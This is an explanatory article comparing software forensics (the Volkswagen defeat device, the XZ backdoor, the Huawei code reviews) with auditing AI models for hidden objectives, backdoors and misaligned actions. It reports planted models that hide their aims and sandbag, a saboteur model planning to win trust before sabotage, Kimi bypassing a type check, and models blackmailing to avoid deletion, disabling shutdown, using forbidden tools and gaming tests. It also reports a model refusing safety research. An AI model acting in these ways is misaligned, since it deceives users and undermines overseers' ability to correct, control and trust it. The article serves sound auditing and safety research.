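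In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later built a similar model in three stages. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. They then rewarded it for exploiting all but five of these biases. The model exploited those five as well, so it had probably learned the general aim of exploiting the biases and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to resist questions about its aim.

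Four teams investigated the original model without knowing what aim Marks and colleagues had planted in it, and three found the aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. The result suggests that access matters, but because only one team lacked it, the difference could also reflect skill or luck.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. One kind of prompt made the model write the user's next message. This was useful because the model had learned to hide the planted behaviour only in the assistant's messages. About 1.2 percent of the user messages it wrote revealed something about the biases. Asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" worked in 11.4 percent of attempts. Low rates can be enough, since an investigator can try hundreds of times and needs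 only one good clue.

The prompts almost never worked on the replica after its final stage of training, so the original result may have depended on how thoroughly Marks and colleagues trained their model not to reveal its aim. An autoencoder feature became active when the replica exploited a bias, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether the feature would have helped an investigator who wasn't already looking for the aim.

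Access to the training data, which contained documents describing the biases the model exploited, is another reason for caution. Malware analysts rarely get anything as useful from the attacker, and neither does someone who downloads a model from a stranger. A company that audits its own model has the data, but the data may not include a document that describes the problem.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game. Single agents succeeded 13 percent of the time and often failed because they held on to an early guess. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were again essential. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new game.

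### Results across many planted models

A single model can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) therefore uses 56 versions of a Llama model. Each was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the behaviour each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

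| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Also: a second AI that varies prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Also: a second AI that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Also: a second AI that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also: a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

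The three best tools don't look inside the model. Changing the activations to encourage honesty did harm because it often made the model confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

The agents' success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Agents succeeded in 51.3 percent of investigations of the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. They succeeded in only 22.2 percent for the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against confessing. Compared with ordinary conversation, tools that look inside the model raised the success rate by about seven percentage points in the easiest group but lowered it slightly in the hardest.

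Some of these failures came from the agent. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now old, so a current one might make better use of the same evidence. This could matter, because in Basque and colleagues' experiment with human analysts, the benefit of a tool also depended on who was using it.

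### Whether looking inside adds anything

An interpretability tool may seem to succeed while adding nothing if the model will explain its own behaviour when asked in the right way. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate what the tool contributes from what the model reveals when asked. They trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter language model to answer yes or no according to a secret rule, which used between one and four of the ten fields in each input. For example, a rule might be to say yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

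Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third to give no explanation. An AI system received ten inputs with the model's answers, and sometimes the output of one tool. It wrote down its guess at the rule, and a second system used that guess to predict the model's answers to 90 new inputs.

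| Information beyond the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP, a refinement of gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it was truthful. When it wasn't, gradients helped a little, and the other internal tools did not reliably help. A gradient measures how much the answer would change if one field changed slightly. Neuron A in the toy layer has gradients of 1 for small boxes and 2 for large ones, and a field it ignored would have a gradient of 0. Gradients therefore show fairly directly which fields affect the answer. According to Zhong and colleagues, many of the other tools mostly reflected which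 fields were present, whether or not the rule used them.

RelP was better at finding the right fields than at working out the rule. Without an explanation, it raised the score for naming the fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on these methods and gained only another one or two percentage points in accuracy.

One of the comparison methods in *Pando* did about as well as gradients without looking inside the model, which is a more awkward result for interpretability. It searches for short decision rules that fit the ten examples, and it scored 77.1 percent without an explanation and 78.5 percent with a false one. Unlike the AI systems, it had been designed with the right kind of rule in mind. Knowing roughly what to look for therefore helped about as much as access to the weights, which fits Yona's account of how reverse engineers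 work.

*Pando* also provides little evidence about backdoors. Its rules divide the inputs roughly in half, so ten random examples usually include both answers. A backdoor changes the answer for almost no inputs, so such a sample would rarely include one that triggers it. If a backdoor makes an order of 7,777 boxes free, the gradient for an order of four small boxes is the same as it would be without the backdoor.

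### Comparing two versions

When software analysts have two versions of a program, they can use a binary diffing tool to match the functions in one version with those in the other and list the ones that changed. If the new version of the delivery program adds the 7,777 rule, the tool will show an extra comparison and jump in one function, and the analyst can ignore thousands of others. Analysts use diffing to find out what a security update repaired, or how a new version of some malware differs from the last. Diffing works less well if the publisher has switched compilers, because many functions then look different but do the same thing.

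Model diffing is the same idea applied to a network before and after further training. Comparing the weights directly is seldom enough, because training can change huge numbers of them slightly, and a list of changed numbers doesn't say what the changes do. Researchers often compare activations instead. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use a simple method:

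1. They run both versions on 10,000 random pieces of web text.
2. They record the activations halfway through each network for the first five tokens of each text.
3. They subtract the old activations from the new ones and average the results. Differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel out, leaving whatever the training added every time.
4. They translate the average difference into related words, or add a multiple of it to the new model's activations to see what it writes.

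One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When Minder and colleagues amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

The test covered 33 models with narrow extra training, for example on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. An AI agent that had the method's results and could ask each version of a model five questions identified at least the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. Without the results, it did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The relative difference was larger for details: the agent earned at least four points out of five for 30 percent of the models with the method and for 1 percent without it.

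The detection is impressive, but Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its training error through a constant slight bias towards baking, which remains even when it processes an unrelated web page. When the researchers removed this bias, the models got worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

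Most training is much more varied than this narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training also weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent on average no longer identified the subject of the narrow training, although some models also learned the false facts less well.

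Planted models can therefore be too easy a test. If every malicious file in a malware test came from one unusual compiler, a scanner could get a perfect score by recognising the compiler and then miss most real malware. Similarly, a tool that succeeds on planted models may be detecting recent training on a narrow subject. In Microsoft's main test, half of the examples used to poison each model contained the trigger, which must have made the trigger easier for the scanner to extract. The *AuditBench* results also fit this explanation. Models trained only on documents about their behaviour were easier to audit than models whose training included ordinary conversations, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

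Model diffing also requires an earlier version that the investigator trusts. This is often realistic, because many shared models are modified copies of well-known ones. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder problem. Investigators get two models that perform almost equally well and must work out which one had harmful training, and finding a difference between the models isn't enough to identify it.

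Planted models can be unrealistically hard as well. Their makers often train them to resist investigators, whereas unplanted behaviour may have no such protection. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mention another difference in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They trained models directly to hide their abilities, so the models didn't need to reason about doing so in writing, where an investigator might have noticed. A model that Anthropic had trained as a saboteur for a later auditing game did write such reasoning. In an Anthropic transcript, it writes about whether a request to release a model is a test and notes that refusing might win it trust for later sabotage. It then refuses, which would have reassured someone who saw only the refusal.

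### What an alert or a clean scan is worth

Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, and a scanner detects 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models. That detection rate is close to that of Microsoft's scanner, which found 41 out of 47.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | About 100 | About 9,890 | 9,990 |

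Only about 8 percent of the alerts are real, even though the scanner classifies about 99 percent of models correctly. False alarms outnumber real ones because clean models are so much more common. Small differences in the false-alarm rate greatly change the share of alerts that are real, and 13 clean models are far too few to measure those differences. Researchers would need to test about 300 clean models with no false alarms to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 percent.

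Malware analysts like those Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed handle such queues by doing the easiest checks first and saving close reading for the few files that still seem important or puzzling. Someone with 109 flagged models could start by grouping copies of the same original, so one investigation might settle several cases. They could then test each reconstructed trigger on its model with new prompts. A person would examine the models that still behave oddly, starting with those that have the most users or can act through other software.

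If a second test were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about eight real alerts and one false alert. But two similar tests tend to make the same mistakes. The clean model that gave similar answers after the phrase about biology would probably do so again in a similar test. Comparing a flagged model with its original would be a better second test, because it relies on different evidence.

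Human investigators raise false alarms too. Every model in the auditing game and *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so neither measures how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model. Taylor and colleagues included harmless decoys in a blind game at the UK's AI Security Institute, some with innocent but odd habits such as overusing double negatives. The investigators couldn't reliably tell the decoys from the models that hid their abilities, and tools that read activations also raised false alarms.

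In the example, a clean scan still lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. That may be enough to trust the model to summarise recipes, but not to give it control of a bank's payments.

The improvement also depends on attackers using the kinds of backdoor that the scanner was built to find. Suppose five of the ten backdoors have triggers that depend on the meaning of a conversation, and the scanner detects none of these. A clean result then lowers the chance of a backdoor only to about 1 in 1,800, but the scan report looks the same. A clean result wouldn't lower the chance at all for the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable. Antivirus companies can estimate what they are missing partly because they keep receiving malware from real attackers, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues had to poison 45 of their 47 models themselves.

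## Case reports from real software and real AI systems

People who investigate real incidents start from something that looks wrong and have to decide when they know enough to act. Unlike investigators in a blind test, they usually can't check their conclusion afterward against a planted answer. Software analysts have been writing up such cases for decades, while people who investigate AI models have only recently begun.

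### The cars that recognised an emissions test

Regulators in the US and Europe test a new car's emissions on a dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a published speed schedule. One American schedule imitates city driving, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads instead. Two Volkswagen models emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating, and the company admitted it.

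The road measurements showed that the cars ran differently outside the laboratory, but not why. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, found the reason in the firmware (software stored in a device) of the Bosch computer that controls the engine. They also had "function sheets", Bosch's own descriptions of the software, which car enthusiasts trade online. The diagram they needed is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page document. It describes a signal called the "customer-specific acoustic condition", a name that suggests engine noise. The signal actually works roughly like this:

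1. It turns on when the engine starts, provided that the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals. Nearly every start meets these conditions.
2. The software tracks how long and how far the car has driven. It compares these figures with up to ten profiles, each of which sets a minimum and maximum distance for every moment of a test. Suppose a profile allows 4 to 6 kilometres after ten minutes. A car that has covered 12 kilometres by then has left that profile for the rest of the trip.
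3. For three of the profiles, turning the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second also counts as leaving. Nobody needs to steer a car on a dynamometer.
4. When the car has left every profile, the signal turns off, and the engine switches to settings that in some cases produced 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

The software therefore treats every trip as a test until something rules that out. Classifying an ordinary trip as a test only makes the car run cleanly for longer than Volkswagen wanted, but classifying a test as an ordinary trip could have exposed the cheating.

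Contag and colleagues then built a tool that searches other firmware for the same device. It found 406 potential defeat devices in 926 firmware images released over eight years. The researchers call these "potential" because they automatically confirmed the effect on only one part of the engine's control system. The other 520 images may still contain defeat devices, since the tool looks for only one known design. The researchers found a different, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X.

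The researchers also found strong evidence that Bosch wrote the code and that the car makers switched it on by entering their own parameters. They could not tell from the binary who had asked for the code or who knew about it. But they could explain how the cheating worked without understanding most of the firmware, because they only had to find one condition and the places where the software used it.

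### A half-second delay

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was measuring the database's speed on a test version of Debian Linux. He noticed that the remote login program was using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the extra time to a compression library, part of a package called XZ Utils, which a login program has little reason to use so heavily. He also remembered seeing odd warnings from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier.

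Freund found that two recent releases of XZ contained a build instruction that was missing from the project's public code repository. When someone built the library as a Debian or Red Hat package, this instruction extracted compiled code from what looked like damaged test files and inserted it into the library. As in Thompson's compiler attack, the inserted code was in the binary, but anyone reading the ordinary source code would have missed it.

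On 29 March Freund published his findings on a security mailing list. He wrote that he was not a security researcher or a reverse engineer, and that he had not yet worked out exactly what the inserted code checked for. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions without waiting to find out. They could act quickly because no compression library has a legitimate reason to tamper with logins secretly, and going back to an older version caused little disruption.

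Other analysts reverse-engineered the code over the following days. The code replaces a function that the login program calls when it checks a cryptographic key. If the key contains a command signed with the attacker's secret key, the computer runs the command. Otherwise, the login proceeds normally. This is close to the signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described for neural networks. Analysts can read the code that checks the signature but cannot produce a signature it would accept. The code also stays inactive under some debugging settings, like the malware that detects sandboxes.

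Nobody has publicly established who was behind "Jia Tan", the account used to gain the maintainers' trust over more than two years and then to publish the releases. The discovery depended on luck, because Freund was not looking for a backdoor and a more efficient one might not have caused a delay that anyone noticed.

### Why Britain's Huawei reviewers could give only limited assurance

The third software investigation began without an incident. The British government was worried about Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment many UK telephone networks used. In 2010 they agreed to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owns the centre, but the staff hold high-level British security clearances, and auditors check every year that they can work independently of Huawei's headquarters. An oversight board, led by the head of the National Cyber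 Security Centre (NCSC), reports on the results.

Huawei gave the reviewers its source code, so they had much better access than most reverse engineers. The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied in its *2016 Annual Report* that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board could offer only "limited assurance" in its *2018 Annual Report*.

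One reason was that the reviewers could not show that the source code they read matched the software running in British networks. Commsrisk, a news site about risks in telecommunications, quotes the 2018 report on this point. The NCSC wanted the centre to build each product from the source code and show that the result was equivalent to the installed binary. This requires a repeatable build, one that produces the same binary every time.

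Many builds are not repeatable, often for innocent reasons, such as a compiler inserting the date, a folder name or a random identifier into the binary. If two binaries differ in 50,000 places, a reviewer has to explain every difference, because a change as small as the 7,777 rule could be among them. Otherwise, even a perfect review of the source code can't establish that the program in the network is safe.

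By the end of 2020, Huawei had met the NCSC's requirement for eight product builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. The company had also promised matching binaries for every official release of its network equipment sold in Britain from that December. These changes made the source review more useful but did not improve the source code.

Poor code was another reason for the limited assurance. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws, caused by particularly poor code, in software that users' equipment could reach. Many products also relied on an old operating system whose mainstream support ended in 2020. Huawei repaired the flaws that the centre reported, and by the end of 2020 only a quarter of the affected circuit boards still needed attention. But the centre kept finding new problems, and the board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's software engineering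 quality that year. Reviewers who keep finding serious flaws in the parts they examine have good reason to expect more in the rest.

The reviewers did not conclude that Huawei had planted a backdoor. Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the 2019 review ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects. The board again offered only limited assurance, as it did in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. It remained unknown whether the unexamined code contained anything malicious.

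Of the three software cases, HCSEC's review most resembles a decision about whether to release an AI model. The analysts of the Volkswagen and XZ code needed to find one harmful mechanism, but HCSEC had to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable. It had about 39 staff, ten years' experience and the source code, but could not give full assurance. Its work was still useful because the government learned what it could not rely on and Huawei had to repair the flaws the centre found.

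### Misalignment or mistake?

Suppose an AI company discovers that its coding agent has deleted the code that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, uses this example to introduce model forensics, the investigation of why a model did something alarming. If the agent was only trying to make the program faster, a filter that asks a person to approve destructive actions might be enough. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it would probably find a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

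The post calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intentions, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. Words like "knew" may suggest too much, since one part of a network could represent an action as wrong while another part produces it. The post therefore treats a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many situations.

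*Model Incrimination* (2026), the paper behind the post, describes a method with two main steps:

1. Investigators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, in many runs of the same task. They use it to list rival explanations. The written reasoning may be misleading, so it is a source of guesses and not a confession.
2. They work out what each explanation predicts, change something in the prompt or the surroundings, and run the task again many times. If the model acts differently in the way that only one explanation predicts, that explanation becomes more likely.

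The investigators can't check their guesses against a known answer, so they look for several independent experiments that support the same conclusion. Reverse engineers would recognise this combination of guessing and focused testing, but the investigators do nearly all of it from outside the model and never find a line of code that settles the question.

### Kimi and the type errors

In one of the paper's six test environments, a user asks Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, to add an automatic check to a code library and then commit the change, which means saving it to the project's official history. The check looks for type errors, such as text where the program expects a number. The library already contains many of these errors, so the new check blocks the commit. Kimi can either fix them all or violate the user's instructions by bypassing the check.

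Kimi took a workaround in 13 percent of runs. At that rate, a set of ten runs would contain no workaround about a quarter of the time. Kimi's written reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes included arguments that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The investigators therefore suspected laziness and tested the idea in two stages.

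They first asked whether Kimi was really avoiding work. If it was, workarounds should become rarer as the number of errors fell, and they did. Another possible explanation was that Kimi honestly believed it should leave the errors alone. In that case, it should sometimes recommend leaving them when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

It was harder to find out whether Kimi believed that the user would object. The investigators let it choose between a broad review of its work, which would reveal the workaround, and a narrow one, which would miss it. If Kimi were hiding something, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after using a workaround than after fixing all the errors, but it did not.

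The post concludes that the laziness is real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, but acknowledges that this could easily be wrong. Kimi might have recognised the test, failed to understand what the choice of review meant, or been unwilling to hide a workaround that it knew was wrong. The last possibility is especially problematic because people who cut corners at work don't always hide it, so their openness is only weak evidence that they thought they were doing nothing wrong. The experiments explain fairly well what made the workarounds more common, but they provide much less evidence about whether Kimi knew they were wrong.

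### Ten alarming behaviours

The post lists ten cases in which a closer look suggested a less sinister explanation than the behaviour itself:

| What the model did | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results when the real ones contained planted false claims about Anthropic | It took the planted text for an attack, which its training had taught it to ignore |
| Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research | They may have taken the request for an attempt to get round their safeguards, judging by similar cases in Claude Opus 4.6 |
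| Claude Mythos Preview used aggressive methods that users would not have approved | It was overzealous about finishing the task |
| Models blackmailed people who threatened to delete them | A line in the prompt told them to consider their ability to keep pursuing their goals. Without it, Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 86 to 18 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro did undesirable things in tests | It often treated the test as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences |
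| Models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism | It was unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. The behaviour disappeared when the instructions said so |
| Gemini models took a forbidden action in a test | They recognised what the test was looking for and did it on purpose |
| Gemini 3 Pro used tools that it had been told not to use | The only permitted tool was broken. Instructions for that situation ended the behaviour |
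| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the answers to a set of practice questions into its solution | It showed poor judgement, and stopped when it had to note after each step whether it was doing this |
| DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test | It often read a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction to score low |

These cases show that an alarming action is poor evidence of a particular motive, but not that the models were safe. An overzealous agent can do as much damage as a disloyal one, and a model that treats a test as a game might treat a real emergency the same way. Claude Opus 4.1 still chose blackmail in 18 percent of runs without the suggestive line.

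Some of the explanations may also be incomplete. *Why did my model do that?*, an earlier post by the same research group, claimed that confusion fully explained why OpenAI's o3 underperformed on purpose. A commenter strongly disagreed, pointing to more thorough earlier experiments that had also examined how sensitive o3 was to the consequences of its score.

### When changing one thing is not enough

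That earlier post, Aditya and Gerson's *Why did my model do that?*, contains an example of how a simple experiment can miss a cause. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main customer used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs, but never did when they replaced the review with harmless material.

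They then removed possible reasons one at a time. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35 percent, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3 percent only when they removed several reasons together. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden seemed to make no difference at first, but after they removed several stronger reasons, the same change lowered the rate from 18 to 13 percent.

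Experiments on ordinary programs can mislead in the same way. Suppose a program rejects an order if the address is missing or the warehouse is empty, and both are true. Fixing either problem alone won't get the order accepted, so someone who tried each fix separately might conclude that neither problem mattered. A reverse engineer would see both conditions in the disassembly, but people investigating a language model have to guess which combinations to try, and ten possible reasons give 1,024 combinations.

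The choice of recipient gave a further clue about the motive. Kimi K2.5 warned the company's board in 88 percent of runs, a reporter in 29 percent, a regulator in 23 percent and landlords in 11 percent. If the motive were only to expose wrongdoing, the model would presumably have told the reporter and the regulator more often. Aditya and Gerson conclude that both the ethics and the recipient's financial stake in the company mattered.

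### Tools that read activations

None of this required looking inside a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether doing so would help. Their system, called CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then investigates it with the kind of experiment used in model forensics. It works in four steps:

1. CHIVE gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 responses to each.
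2. A second AI model reads the responses and picks out something unexpected.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, runs each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Another AI model judges how well the results support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain a short function that returned the random number `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. If `max` is 10 and `min` is 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only one of 30. The original names had misled the model, much as "acoustic condition" might mislead someone reading Volkswagen's firmware.

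Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to estimate the probability that the change would make a real difference to the behaviour. A real difference meant a rise or fall of at least 50 percentage points, and changes of 15 points or less counted as making none. In some versions of the test, Claude could also use one of three tools that read the other model's activations:

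- A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active at each point in the text.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations in words.
- An activation oracle answers questions about them.

No version with a tool did better than the version that saw only the conversation. This held for two target models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had another AI model, Claude Fable 5, search overnight for better ways to use the tools, and it found none.

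The tools sometimes provided useful clues. For the random-number function, one tool's output described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the names. But the tools missed the cause or suggested a wrong one about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, which Claude could already see in the conversation, but hardly ever connected the two. Among the changes that made a difference, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated a cause and effect in only 0.6 percent of cases.

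A debugger has a similar weakness if an analyst uses it only to view a program's memory. For the order of four small boxes and five large ones, the memory would contain 4, 5 and 17, but the analyst would need the code to find the instruction that computes 17 from 4 and 5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the equivalent for networks may be to study weights or circuits as well as activations, although better tools for reading activations might also work.

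All three tools had helped investigators find deliberately planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think such behaviour was easier to find because the traces that narrow training leaves in the activations stand out from the conversation. When Gemma misread the function, however, the cause was one of many possible causes in the prompt.

### What the result says about looking inside

The test put interpretability tools at a disadvantage because its answers came from rerunning the model with a different prompt, which anyone with access to the model could do without a tool. The tools were also limited to reading activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study, a coauthor called the test fair and the result a reason to trust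 the tools less. But the coauthor also argued that looking inside a model is most promising where experiments from outside are very difficult.

The main example is a model that avoids harming someone because it recognises that it is being tested, but never writes this down. An investigator would ideally rerun the situation in a form that looks completely real, but it is hard to build a convincing scene in which a model believes it could kill someone. A tool that detected the model's unstated suspicion would therefore provide evidence that nothing else could.

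Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It might report, for example, that a model believed its workaround for a permission check was legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have stayed within its permissions had it believed otherwise. In their summary for Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive evidence at most. They also note that most of the case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with those of someone who only reads the conversation, so readers can't tell what the tool added.

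Asking the model directly may not reveal more. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and both improved. But each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well after training on the same data, so they had probably learned from the examples rather than by observing themselves.

For now, the study supports starting with cheap experiments that test a system from the outside, just as most malware analysts start by running a suspicious file. A CHIVE investigation cost about one or two dollars. Interpretability tools can still help researchers choose what to test next, but their explanations need to be tested by experiment before anyone relies on them.

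### Defeat devices and evaluation awareness

Volkswagen's cars and AI models with evaluation awareness pose the same basic problem for testers, because good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in some runs of one set of simulated audits. But a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. The Gemini models in the table, for example, took the forbidden action on purpose.

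Aditya and Gerson therefore distinguish between noticing that a situation seems artificial and working out what the test is measuring. A model can only adjust its behaviour to please a tester if it has some idea of what the tester wants. In the email experiment, Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that it might be in a simulation, but it warned investors at about the same rate in those runs as in the others. This comparison is useful but incomplete, since the model may have suspected a simulation in the other runs without writing it down. Anthropic similarly warns that choosing conversations in which a model never mentions a test is far from enough to rule out subtler kinds of evaluation awareness.

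Regulators could get around the defeat device by measuring emissions on the road, where it switched itself off. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," said Kirill Levchenko, who worked on the Volkswagen study, in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*. AI developers can similarly monitor models in real use, and several have begun to monitor their internal coding agents.

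Testers can also make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a test environment whose records the tested models could not reliably distinguish from those of real use. This removes some obvious clues, just as turning the steering wheel during a car test would defeat software that checks whether the wheel is moving. But a tester can copy the fixed set of measurements that a car's computer receives, whereas a language model might recognise a test from almost anything in a long text, including details that no person would notice. Monitoring real use also has a limit, because a road test does little harm, while waiting for an AI model to do something dangerous might do serious harm.

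### What software investigators could rely on

The Volkswagen researchers had a fixed binary that they could study for as long as they liked and share with others. An AI model's weights are also fixed, but an incident may depend on more than the weights. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and an agent may have used websites or files that have since changed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this unpredictability a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says companies need to save at least the full record of messages and copies of the files. Even then, investigators may have to use another language model to imitate the websites.

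Outsiders could also get the cars' software without Volkswagen's help. Contag and colleagues obtained firmware from the company's website for repair shops and from car enthusiasts. Anyone can download Kimi's weights, but the leading American companies keep theirs secret. Outside investigators of those models must rely on whatever access the company grants or on what they can learn by sending the model messages.

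The law also made the car case simpler. US regulations define a defeat device as one that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in normal driving, with a few exceptions, such as preventing accidents. The definition depends on what the device does, so investigators don't have to establish what its designers intended. In the early 1990s, General Motors made some Cadillacs run on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, to stop the engine from stalling. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off. The company had an engineering reason, but it still paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

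The question is harder in model forensics, because its definition of misalignment depends on what the model knew. Developers could avoid part of this difficulty by setting standards about effects, such as a rule that an agent must never disable its own monitoring. They would then only need to show that the agent had disabled it. But they would still have to investigate the cause to choose a remedy, as the case of the deleted monitoring code shows.

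Finally, the software investigators found conditions they could read in the code, such as the 20 degrees in the steering check or the verification of the XZ attacker's signature. Other analysts could confirm these findings by following the instructions one by one. Investigators of AI models have statistics from repeated runs instead, and nobody has yet found the place in a large language model's weights that corresponds to "if this is a test".

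### The cases nobody publishes

Published cases make investigations look more successful than they are. Freund found the XZ backdoor because it was slow, and nobody knows how many faster ones remain undetected. Volkswagen's device became famous after a measurement had shown that something was wrong. An analyst who spends three months on a program and finds nothing has little to write up, even if the program contains a backdoor.

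The AI cases have the same problem. The ten benign explanations come from a post whose stated aim is to convince readers that alarming behaviour often has an innocent cause. They show that this can happen but not how often. CHIVE's test also leaves out behaviours without a clear cause, such as a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial change to the prompt. Excluding them was reasonable because the test needed correct answers, and Karvonen and colleagues got similar results when they included those behaviours. But investigators of real incidents can't exclude cases that lack a clear cause.

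Successful uses of interpretability tools should be checked against what could be guessed without them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, the model had answered an English question in Russian because of faulty training examples. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone, so the tool's suggestions, though useful, may not have been necessary.
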